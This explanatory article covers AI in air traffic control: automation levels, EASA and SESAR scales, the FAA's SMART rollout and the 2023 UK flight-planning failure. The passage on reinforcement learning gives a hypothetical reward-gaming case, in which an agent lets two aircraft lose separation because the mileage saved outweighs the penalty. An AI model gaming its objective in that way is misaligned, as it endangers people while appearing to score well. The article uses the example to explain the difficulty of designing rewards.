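# AI in air traffic control: analytics, decision support and automated routing compared

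## How air traffic is controlled and where AI could take part

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in good order, on the ground and in the air. Controllers tell pilots where to fly, how high and how fast, mostly by voice over the radio. Computers have supported them for decades by processing flight plans, showing aircraft on a screen and sounding alarms. Artificial intelligence could take on more of the work by predicting traffic before flights depart, warning and advising controllers while aircraft are in the air, and choosing and issuing some of the instructions itself.

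Controllers still make nearly all the decisions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe control as a manual task in which tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. Several of them work at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, so they know the ordinary control room well, but some trial systems elsewhere do more than the tools they describe.

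### One flight from schedule to landing

A few hours before a morning flight from Madrid to Amsterdam, the airline files a flight plan with the route, cruising level, speed and departure time. The plan goes to flow managers, who balance the number of flights against what the airspace and airports can handle. In Europe they work at Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation that coordinates traffic across the continent. In the United States they work at a command centre run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

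Flow managers plan traffic by sector, a block of airspace handled by one controller or a small team. Each sector can take a limited number of flights an hour. Suppose the morning's plans put 52 flights into a sector over northern France in an hour when its controllers can take 44. The flow managers can ask the local centre to split the sector between two teams, or they can send some flights another way or hold some on the ground. If they hold flights, the Madrid flight may get a take-off slot 25 minutes later than its airline wanted. A person decides to restrict the sector, but a computer program assigns the individual slots in the order the flights had planned to reach it.

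At Madrid, tower controllers guide the aircraft to the runway and clear it for take-off. Another controller steers it out of the busy airspace around the airport, and it then passes through a series of en-route sectors. Before it crosses into each new sector, the two sectors' teams agree on a transfer point and the level at which the aircraft will arrive. Controllers call this coordination. The pilot then changes radio frequency and reports to the new controller.

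Each sector controller's main duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. In the training course that Carvell and colleagues used, as in most en-route airspace, this is 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one of the two is required, so two airliners may cross at the same spot on the map if one is 1,000 feet above the other. Nearer to airports, where radar is more precise and aircraft fly more slowly, controllers often use a sideways minimum of 3 nautical miles. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and en-route controllers spend most of their day resolving conflicts before separation is lost.

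What a machine would have to copy depends heavily on how controllers resolve conflicts. Carvell and colleagues report that NATS teaches its trainees a fail-safe method, in which an instruction should keep aircraft separated even if the controller never gives another one. This habit contributes much more to safety than fast reactions do. If the Madrid flight wants to climb and another aircraft is about to cross above it, the controller can limit the climb to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, so that the two pass safely even if the radio then fails. Or the controller can turn the other aircraft to pass behind the Madrid flight, which can then climb at once. Either way, nobody has to remember to act by a certain time afterwards.

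Sometimes a controller misses a conflict, or a pilot climbs or descends past the assigned level. The next safeguard is the conflict alert, an alarm on the controller's screen that typically goes off two minutes or less before two aircraft would lose separation. It shows which aircraft are involved, and the controller decides how to keep them apart.

The last layer is in the cockpit and involves no controller. TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, exchanges signals with the equipment on nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. At cruising height, about 35 seconds before that moment, it gives the pilots a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots follow TCAS even if a controller has just told them the opposite.

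On an ordinary day neither of these alarms sounds. The Madrid flight starts to descend over Belgium, an approach controller fits it into the line of arrivals for Amsterdam, and a tower controller clears it to land.

### The time left before harm

The layers differ most obviously in how much time people have to act. Two jets, each flying at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour), approach head-on at a combined 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute.

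| Time before the aircraft would meet | Distance apart | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 240 miles | A controller agrees a different level with the next sector |
| 5 minutes | 80 miles | A controller turns one aircraft slightly, or stops its climb |
| 2 minutes | 32 miles | A conflict alert sounds |
| 35 seconds | about 9 miles | TCAS instructs both crews |
| 19 seconds | 5 miles | If they are at the same level, separation is gone |

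The aircraft lose separation 19 seconds before they would meet, so an alert two minutes before they would meet leaves 101 seconds to prevent the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller needs 20 seconds to look at the pair and choose a remedy. Speaking the instruction and hearing the pilot read it back takes 15 more, and the aircraft needs 10 to begin its descent. At 1,500 feet a minute, it then takes 40 seconds to get 1,000 feet below the other. The total is 85 seconds, which leaves a margin of 16. Another pilot talking on the frequency at the wrong moment could use that up. A controller who sees the same conflict 15 minutes ahead would have time to go through this sequence ten times.

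Aircraft approach each other fastest when they meet head-on. Two jets flying at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles close at about 11 miles a minute. A jet that follows another and is 30 knots faster gains only half a mile a minute, so if it starts 10 miles behind, ten minutes pass before it is closer than the 5-mile limit allows. Distance on the screen is therefore a poor guide to urgency, which is one reason controllers want software that predicts where aircraft will be.

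Flow management works on a timescale of hours. If a forecast puts 44 flights in the French sector and 52 turn up, the controllers have too much to do, but no collision is imminent, and their supervisor can split the sector or refuse further traffic. Planning errors can still cause harm, because overloaded controllers miss more conflicts. A wrong forecast or a failed planning computer can also affect every flight through a region, whereas a wrong turn involves two aircraft.

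### The authority the machine holds

The uses of AI can be classified by time and by authority, meaning what the software may do without a person's agreement. Three roles cover most of the range.

Back-end analytics is software that analyses or predicts traffic for planners and gives no instructions to aircraft. SMART, the FAA's new system for planning traffic before departure, is one example. Decision support is software that warns a controller or proposes an action, which the controller accepts or rejects. Conflict alerts are the oldest common example. Automated routing is software that itself chooses and issues a route, level, speed or departure time.

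Speed and risk don't always increase from analytics to decision support to automated routing. The European slot program is automated routing by this definition, because it chooses and issues departure times, yet it works hours ahead and a mistake usually causes only delay. A conflict alert has no authority but works in the last two minutes. TCAS is outside air traffic control, but it has more authority than any system in the control room because a controller has no time to take part in the last half-minute.

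The two scales also interact, because the authority to override a machine is worth only as much as the time left to use it. 

If routing software wrongly turns an aircraft head-on towards another one 20 miles away, the two lose separation after closing 15 miles, which takes 56 seconds. A controller who needs the 85 seconds worked out above cannot override the software in time. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, makes the general point in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It would help more for the software to issue only instructions that stay safe when nobody follows them up, as trainee controllers learn to do, than for the controller to respond faster.

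### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried for decades to describe authority more finely than three roles allow. An early, widely used scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the middle levels, it suggests one option, or acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. At the highest, it acts regardless of human input.

A single scale hides the fact that a system can do a great deal of one kind of work and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a low or a high degree:

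- acquiring information, such as combining several radars into one picture;
- analysing it, such as predicting that two aircraft will come too close;
- deciding, such as choosing which aircraft to turn;
- acting, such as sending the instruction to the cockpit.

A conflict alert automates the first two almost completely and the others not at all. The model also came with a warning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A controller who waits for software to find conflicts instead of searching for them has a different job, and may be less able to notice a conflict the software misses.

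Levels of automation are useful for specifying who may do what, but it is more doubtful that they predict how well people will perform. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning found that models of this type had little use in predicting performance. Their evidence comes from outside aviation, but there is no obvious reason why air traffic controllers would be different, so knowing a system's level cannot replace a trial with the people who will use it.

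The European regulator, EASA, based its own scale on the four functions. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts systems by what the machine does and how much authority the human user keeps. The paper covers Levels 1A to 3B, and the agency's 2026 description adds a Level 0 below them. The air traffic examples in the table are illustrations, and EASA has not classified them.

| EASA level | What the machine does | Authority of the human user | Air traffic example |
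|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not at issue | Sorting a year of recorded flights by how far each strayed from its plan |
| 1A | Supports a person in gathering or analysing information | Full | Showing a controller how fast a departing jet will probably climb |
| 1B | Supports a person in deciding | Full | Listing headings that would resolve a conflict |
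| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under a person's direction | Full | Sending a new level to the cockpit once the controller has approved it |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Handling the simple flights in a sector while the controller handles the rest |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in when alerted | Limited | Running a quiet sector at night while one controller oversees several |
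| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | Keeping small drones apart with nobody on duty |

The example for 2A relies on data link, text messages between controller and aircraft that replace some voice instructions.

The roles only partly correspond to the levels. Back-end analytics is not always Level 0, because a flow manager who acts on a forecast is a user whose decision it supports. Decision support covers Levels 1A and 1B, and also 2A when the controller approves each message before the software sends it. Automated routing begins when the software makes the choice itself.

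EASA's boundaries between levels are unclear in places. The concept paper has the user carry out every action at Level 1 in one passage, but allows some automatic action at that level in another. Applicants in doubt must assume the higher level. The scale also applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conflict alert built from fixed rules gets no level, although a learned one doing the same job would.

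Another European scale uses similar numbers for different things. *Automation roadmap*, from SESAR JU, the EU partnership that develops new air traffic technology, describes the human as an enhanced decision-maker at level 1, a director at level 2, a supervisor at level 3 and a safeguarder at level 4. At level 2, the human reviews a solution that the software has worked out and has the final say, which is closer to EASA's 1B than to EASA's Level 2. Unlike an EASA level, which is fixed at the most the system can do, a SESAR level can change during a shift. Software running at level 4 is meant to suggest dropping to level 3 or lower when it nears the limits of its design.

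SESAR JU's targets for European air traffic management are level 0 on its own automation scale in 2030, level 2 in 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight in 2045. Changing the human role from director to safeguarder between 2035 and 2045 would be a very large step.

### What counts as AI

SESAR JU also notes that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI. Whether a program counts as AI depends on the definition. The regulator EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines AI broadly, as any technology that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition covers at least four methods, which fail in different ways.

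Hand-written rules are the oldest method. Programmers ask experts what they do and write it down as conditions, such as "if two aircraft are in conflict and one is climbing, stop the climb." Hawk, one of the two agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, uses a decision tree of such rules, drawn from expert interviews and training materials. An engineer can read the rules and find the one that caused a bad instruction. However, the rules don't cover situations that nobody anticipated.

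An optimisation program searches for the plan that best meets a goal within set limits. For example, it might try to add as few miles as possible to the flights in a sector while keeping every pair of aircraft at least 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs. Even if the only choice for each pair were which aircraft gives way, there would be 2 to the power of 105 combinations, or about 4 followed by 31 zeros. No computer can try them all, so programs use methods that find good plans without checking every combination. Falcon, the other agent in the same tests, adjusts waypoints and levels over many rounds and keeps the changes that improve the plan. An optimiser can find a good solution to the wrong problem, for example if its model of the wind is inaccurate or its designers left out a limit that every controller knows.

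In supervised learning, the program works out the rule from examples with known answers. Developers might collect thousands of past climbs, each with the aircraft type, the weather and the climb rate that followed. The program makes predictions, measures how far they are from the recorded answers, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It can pick up patterns that no expert could state, but it can also be badly wrong about flights unlike those in its examples. For this reason, EASA asks developers to declare an operational domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. More data can fill gaps in the examples but cannot remove randomness in the data, such as radar noise.

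In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by practice instead of from examples. It controls simulated traffic, receives rewards and penalties for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. The scoring is hard to set. If a loss of separation deducts 1,000 points and each extra mile flown deducts one, an agent that saves 1,001 miles by letting two aircraft come too close has improved its score. A larger penalty discourages that trade, but designers still have to put a number on everything a controller cares about. The agent also learns only as much about real traffic as the simulator contains.

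Much of the automation that people call AI in air traffic control belongs to the first two kinds. The slot program follows rules. ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, is built on heuristics, or practical rules of thumb, according to Carvell and colleagues, who consider it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions. EASA, the regulator, listed optimisation under statistical approaches in its 2023 roadmap, but a later set of its slides, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, put it with logic and expert systems. Whether engineers can trace an output back to a written requirement matters more than the label. Presumably for this reason, aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, according to the 2023 roadmap. EASA's March 2024 guidance left out reinforcement learning and Level 3, but a new edition, released for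 comment in June 2026, covers both (EASA, 2026).

### How possible harm sets the standard of evidence

Aviation regulators require different levels of proof for different systems, on the principle, set out in EASA's concept paper, that the worse the effect of a failure, the less probable the failure must be. For large aircraft, the usual target is that a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such figures for hardware because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and a fault in it produces the same error each time the same situation arises. Testing software for a billion hours on a single machine would take more than 100,000 years.

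Regulators set an assurance level for each software function, which determines how strict the development evidence must be. Engineers assess what harm could result if the function failed, how severe it would be, and how likely the failure is to cause it, given that a controller or another system might catch the problem. A function whose failure could readily lead to a collision gets the strictest level. The level is lower if a collision would require a series of further failures, and lower still if the failure would only add to a controller's workload. European levels for air traffic software run from 1, the strictest, to 4. At the strict end, developers must typically trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests, and have independent people check their work.

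Machine learning does not fit this approach well, because its behaviour comes from data and no line of code corresponds to a requirement. It also makes errors at a rate that developers can measure, which ordinary software does not. EASA wants developers to use those measurements to estimate cautiously how often the model will fail in service, but admits that this is still difficult. In general, it requires the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

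How far people rely on the output matters as well. The agency argues in its EASA conference paper that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its results, but does need it if the results go unchecked into safety-related work. For example, a flow manager could use a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb to forecast how busy a sector will be at noon. A controller could use it to judge whether a departing jet will get above crossing traffic in time, and routing software could use it to clear the jet to climb with nobody checking. The developer would need far more evidence for the last use than for the first, even if the model were identical.

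## The FAA's SMART system for planning traffic before departure

The FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) software predicts when and where traffic will exceed the capacity of a sector or airport, and suggests other routes or departure times before the aircraft take off. It sends nothing to pilots, so it is back-end analytics, probably at Level 1B on EASA's scale. The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to the whole country on 10 November. On 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that validation was still under way.

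### The contract and the launch

Three companies competed for the work in the spring of 2026. Palantir builds data analytics platforms for governments and businesses, Thales is a French electronics group, and Air Space Intelligence (ASI) is a start-up whose software airlines already used. Each built the FAA a digital twin, a simulation of American airspace and its traffic. On 22 June the FAA chose ASI. Reuters reported in *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* that the contract was worth $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), did not explain why the agency chose ASI over the other two. ASI's chief executive stressed that the technology was "commercially proven", which may have mattered a lot because the FAA wanted a system running by the autumn.

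The contract covers Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) and SMART. FMDS is to replace the ageing Traffic Flow Management System and become the main system at the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. It will estimate current and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and live positions, and managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes. SMART is an addition to FMDS but has gone into use first. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford told the subcommittee that the FAA had picked SMART out of the larger project because it could be tested with airlines while FMDS was in development.

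CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reported that in mid-June, before the award, FAA certification adviser Steve Fulton described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. The agency meant to begin in high-level en-route airspace and expand as it validated the process. In September it instead limited the introduction to the area around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Two reports on the launch, FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* and Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), do not mention an altitude limit.

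The altitude and regional limits could both apply to route changes. A flight from Dulles to Denver spends most of its time above 24,000 feet, and planners could change only that part of its route. But an altitude limit would mean little for delaying or rescheduling a flight, since both affect the whole flight. According to Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights that airlines had cancelled because of bad weather. The regional limit therefore most likely replaced the altitude limit Fulton described, at least for scheduling. The regional limit lasted 50 days. Since 10 November, SMART has covered the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, including the high-level traffic in the June plan.

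### From data streams to a recommendation

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The FAA used to keep much of this information in separate systems, and its staff had to piece it together from numerous screens and spreadsheets. Having the information in one place would help planners even without AI.

The FAA has disclosed more about these inputs than about the models that process them. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers were still asking which models it contains. The description below therefore covers how flow management software generally works, with the details the FAA has given about SMART.

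The software first predicts each flight's trajectory, using the route, cruising level, aircraft type and forecast wind to calculate when the flight will enter and leave each sector. Before take-off, the largest error often comes from the departure time, since an aircraft that leaves 15 minutes late reaches every sector about 15 minutes late. Machine learning can help by finding patterns in past traffic. For example, it might find that the first departure to Chicago from a certain airport tends to leave nine minutes late when it rains.

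Next the software adds up the flights forecast for each sector and airport, hour by hour, and compares the totals with capacity. Capacity must also be forecast, because a thunderstorm can close half a sector and a centre short of staff may have to run two sectors as one. Where demand exceeds capacity, the software searches for flights that could take another route or leave at another time. It then recounts, because a flight that avoids one sector enters another.

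FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour, and the forecast for the hour from 5 pm is 46, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the forecast's errors) of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true number will be within 5 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The limit of 40 is 6 flights, or 1.2 standard deviations, below the forecast, and 88% of a bell curve lies above that point, so an overload is about 88% likely.

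The planners can pick eight of the flights due to enter near the end of the hour and hold them on the ground just long enough that they enter after 6 pm. This lowers the forecast to 38, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the limit, and the chance of an overload is then 34%. If each flight waits 20 minutes, the delays total 160 minutes. The hour after 6 pm must also have room for eight more aircraft.

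| Flights held | Forecast for the hour | Chance of more than 40 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 88% | none |
| 4 | 42 | 66% | 80 minutes |
| 8 | 38 | 34% | 160 minutes |
| 12 | 34 | 12% | 240 minutes |
| 16 | 30 | 2% | 320 minutes |

Holding eight flights instead of four lowers the risk of overworking the controllers by 31 percentage points, while holding 16 instead of 12 lowers it by only about nine for the same extra delay. Someone still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and if the software applies one threshold everywhere, that decision applies to every sector in the country.

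With a forecast standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5, planners could reach the 12% risk by holding nine flights instead of 12, and the 2% risk by holding 11 instead of 16. The most convincing case for machine learning in flow management is that better forecasts let planners impose less delay as a precaution. Rerouting often causes even less delay. An extra 30 miles adds less than four minutes for a jet flying at 480 knots, provided that the neighbouring sector has room.

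All these percentages depend on the standard deviation being right. If it is really 8, holding eight flights leaves a 40% chance of overload. As long as nobody acts on the forecasts, a developer can check them by collecting all the hours given an 88% chance of overload and seeing whether about 88% of them were overloaded. Once planners start to hold flights, many of the predicted overloads never happen, and the traffic record alone cannot show which of them would have happened without the holds. A clean test therefore needs a period in which the software makes forecasts that planners do not use.

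### The 96% confidence level

Before the FAA had chosen a supplier, Bedford gave the best-known figure for SMART's accuracy. At an airline conference on 28 May, he said that all three digital twins represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator*. He did not define "confidence level" in the remarks CAPA quotes.

In statistics, a confidence level is how often a method of calculating a range will capture the true value. A forecast of 20 to 70 flights might be right 96% of the time but too wide to be useful, so the level means little without the width of the range. Bedford presumably meant accuracy in a looser sense, in which case the meaning of the figure depends on what the vendors counted.

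The 96% figure would be a good result if it meant that 96% of the simulated flights entered each sector within a few minutes of the real ones. In an hour with 46 flights, only about two would be badly misplaced. But if it meant that the simulation was right about whether a sector was overloaded in 96% of hours, it could be worthless. If one hour in 25 is overloaded, a program that always answers "no overload" is also right 96% of the time.

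A figure like 96% is also hard to interpret because a simulation built from recorded traffic ought to reproduce that traffic. Planners need it to predict accurately what will happen on days that were not in the data, especially days with storms, and after they move flights. The lawmakers who wrote to the FAA in October asked for performance figures in severe weather, with degraded data and during system outages, which would be much more informative than 96%. Three competing products also got the same score, which makes it look more like a rough impression or a pass mark than a measurement that could help the FAA choose between them.

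### Whether SMART has saved anything

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons of fuel.

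These savings could be real, but they are reported without a comparison. Planners rerouted flights around congestion long before SMART existed, so they might have saved part of the 10 minutes without it. The average also leaves out flights that SMART did not reroute, some of which may have been delayed when rerouted flights moved into their airspace. A fair test would show planners SMART's recommendations on randomly chosen days, withhold them on the other days, and compare the delays of all flights in the region.

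Bedford also told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this claim by running the software on that day's data, using only what was available at each moment, to see what it recommends.

Bedford made a far bigger claim at the May conference, saying that removing the clashes and padding from a month's airline schedule would save about a billion dollars. Padding is the extra time that airlines build into their timetables because they expect delays. It has grown over the years, and Bedford said in December that a flight from Atlanta to New York takes almost 40 minutes longer than it did 20 years ago, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that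 hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

By rough arithmetic, a billion dollars buys 10 million minutes of airline flying at an assumed $100 a minute. Spread over a month of 25,000 airline flights a day, that is about 13 minutes off every flight in the country, which isn't absurd given how much padding there is. But an airline that cuts 13 minutes from its timetable saves money only if the delays disappear too. Otherwise its flights arrive late. At the same assumed price, the savings that the FAA reported for SMART's first 50 days come to $180,000. They result from small changes to a few flights, whereas saving a billion would require the FAA and the airlines to rebuild the whole timetable, so the small result neither confirms nor refutes the large claim.

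### Two meanings of "conflict"

Officials have insisted since the launch that SMART does not separate aircraft. Yet the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that the software identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". Reyner (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a system that would extend conflict prediction from 15 minutes to two hours. If "conflict" has its usual meaning in air traffic control, SMART appears to do the controller's job earlier.

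The FAA mostly uses "conflict" in another sense, to mean a clash between demand and capacity, such as when 46 flights are due to use a sector with room for 40. In the statement that Reyner quotes, the agency talks about adjusting departure times to resolve conflicts. When it announced the contract, Bedford spoke of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays.

It would also be very hard to separate specific pairs of aircraft two hours ahead. A jet at 480 knots covers 120 miles in 15 minutes. If wind changes its speed by 2% from the forecast, it will be 2.4 miles from its predicted position, which is less than the 5-mile minimum separation. After two hours it has covered 960 miles and the error is 19 miles. Leaving five minutes late adds another 40 miles. At that range a program can predict that two busy streams of traffic will cross at about the same time, but it cannot reliably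 predict that two given flights will pass within 5 miles of each other. Planners might move one of the streams, but controllers still have to find and separate the pairs that actually meet.

Officials are right that humans keep authority over air traffic. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." He later called SMART "dumb AI" and repeated that controllers stay in charge. A recommendation must get past specialists in Washington, the command centre and a local manager before it changes anything, and they normally have hours to consider it.

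How useful their review is depends on the number of reroutes. With fewer than four a day, the three groups can study each one properly. If SMART recommended changes to 1% of 25,000 daily flights, they would have 250 a day to review, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would be a more serious concern. The lawmakers asked in October whether the FAA records which recommendations local managers accept and which they override. A record of those decisions, and of which turned out to be right, would be better evidence of human control than an assurance from Duffy.

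The FAA has been less consistent about whether SMART improves safety. FedScoop reported at the launch that the tool was meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, but the FAA's fact sheet claims that it helps controllers keep aircraft safely apart. If so, it helps indirectly, by keeping their sectors from becoming overloaded.

### The complaint that the FAA was moving too fast

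Airlines had been discussing SMART with the FAA for months before the award. Reuters reported that by June they were privately worried about how the agency would decide which flights to move and whether it could be ready by the autumn.

Airlines care which flights are delayed because some delays cost them more than others. In the worked example, someone has to choose eight of 46 flights to delay. Flights already in the air cannot wait on the ground, so the delay tends to fall on short flights from nearby airports and on the airlines that operate them. An airline might also prefer to delay three half-empty flights rather than one full of passengers with connections, but the FAA's planners would know this only if the airline told them. The main airline trade group, Airlines for America, publicly welcomed the contract and praised the FAA's willingness to work with its members.

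Three days before the launch, Politico reported that airlines were alarmed at the FAA's haste. In their October letter, published by the office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the lawmakers cited the article to show that airline officials did not think the tool was yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". They added that some frontline safety staff had heard of the launch only days ahead, or not at all, and asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had explained its testing and training.

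The FAA replied that it would go step by step. "We slow roll this," Duffy said at the launch, and he suggested that travellers might notice no difference by Christmas. The agency planned a 90-day evaluation in the Washington area, ending on 20 December, but expanded SMART nationwide on day 50. Bedford said in December that people in the industry had asked to try it on routes outside the capital region, so at least some operators seem to have wanted the FAA to go faster.

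A staged rollout is a good answer to the complaint only if the FAA uses the results of each stage to decide whether to begin the next. Hank Johnson, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, asked Bedford at the hearing which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had put a safety officer on the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems. Both are sensible precautions, but MeriTalk reports that he named no benchmarks.

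In mid-October, 23 House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and FMDS. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they feared, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a risk with generative models, while a predictive model is more likely to produce a wrong number that looks correct. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, was somewhat less worried after talking to Bedford but still called for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers.

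Twenty-four House Democrats were complaining by 24 November that they had received no substantive information to prove that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). Davis reports that officials said operational testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. Both accounts may be true, because the FAA could have tested the system without showing Congress the results. In that case, outsiders could not judge how good the tests were.

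Suspicion of SMART grew when the FAA stopped departures across the country for about four hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. According to Bedford in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a contractor's technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a new router on a faulty fibre-optic line. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which brought the telecommunications network down. The contractor gave a somewhat different explanation, incompatible routers, but neither explanation involves SMART. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

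### When the forecast is wrong

The same separation means that a forecasting error cannot turn an aircraft or silence an alarm. It reaches controllers as too much traffic.

In the worked example, the planners hold eight flights and expect 38. In about one such hour in 44, at least 48 will arrive, perhaps because a storm has drifted across the next sector and pilots there have asked to go around it. If each flight spends 12 minutes in the sector, the controller has nearly ten aircraft to handle at a time, compared with eight in a full but manageable hour. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs that could come into conflict, up from 28 with eight. If every flight also needs a minute of radio time, 48 flights leave 12 minutes in the hour for anything unexpected.

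Besides splitting the sector, the supervisor can add a second controller or ask neighbouring sectors to send aircraft at wider intervals. The command centre can stop more flights from taking off, but this doesn't affect those already in the air. If a controller still misses a conflict, the conflict alert and TCAS work as before.

A wrong forecast can weaken the best of these protections before anyone needs it. A manager who expects 38 flights may combine two sectors or send a controller on a break, leaving nobody free to split the sector when the extra traffic appears. The more often SMART is right, the more tempted managers will be to staff this tightly, particularly while controllers are in short supply. The remedy is to staff for the forecast's likely error as well as its average, so that a team expecting 38 flights could handle 48.

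Traffic forecasts that are too high do less harm than those that are too low, but they delay some flights unnecessarily, and rerouted flights may crowd a neighbouring sector. A planning system that every centre shares can also fail completely, as the British one did in August 2023.

### Palantir's search for patterns in past safety data

Palantir lost the competition for SMART, but it told investors that the FAA had hired it to provide a data analytics tool for aviation safety. The tool uses Foundry, Palantir's platform for combining and searching large sets of records. According to *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* (Werner, 2026), the hope is that the models will identify places that cause more problems than normal, so that the FAA can respond with new guidance, investment or upgrades.

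For example, if one airport has 30 close calls in 300,000 flights and another has 12 in 40,000, the second has fewer incidents but three times the rate, so an analyst would want to look there first. The software can repeat this comparison for every runway, route, hour and type of aircraft, which is far more combinations than people could check by hand. It will also find patterns that are due only to chance. If it checks 500 equally safe airports and flags any with a record so bad that it would occur by chance one time in 100, it will flag about five of them.

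No flight has to wait for the results of the safety search, so analysts can spend weeks reading the original reports and talking to an airport's controllers before they recommend a change. SMART's planners have hours at most for a flight due to leave the same afternoon. In the safety search, a false alarm wastes some of the analysts' time. A missed pattern is more dangerous, because traffic continues as before and nobody has a reason to look again until the next close call. Pilots and controllers may also report incidents less often at some airports than at others, so the airport with the fewest reports could be the one that most needs attention.

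## The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, the computer that prepares flight plans for British controllers stopped working, and so did its backup. The resulting cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers. The software followed rules that programmers had written and contained no AI. The failure is still useful for judging AI planning tools, because a whole country depended on one planning system and it failed on an input that nobody had tested.

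### One plan and two places called DVL

Airlines file flight plans with Eurocontrol, which adds waypoints (named points along the route) and sends each plan to the countries the flight will cross. In Britain, a program called FPRSA-R extracts the UK part of the route and converts it for the older computer that gives controllers flight data.

At 08:32 FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes what happened next. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched the airline's filed plan for the point where it would leave. Eurocontrol had added that exit point, so it was not in the airline's plan. The program tried the next waypoint, which was also missing,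 and then the one after that, DVL, which it found. But Eurocontrol's DVL was Deauville, in northern France, and the airline's was Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The two are about 4,000 nautical miles apart, according to the preliminary report by NATS (2023), the company that runs the system.

The flight now appeared to leave the UK long before entering it. The program raised a critical exception, an error it could not work around, and disconnected itself so that it could not pass bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both had stopped within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

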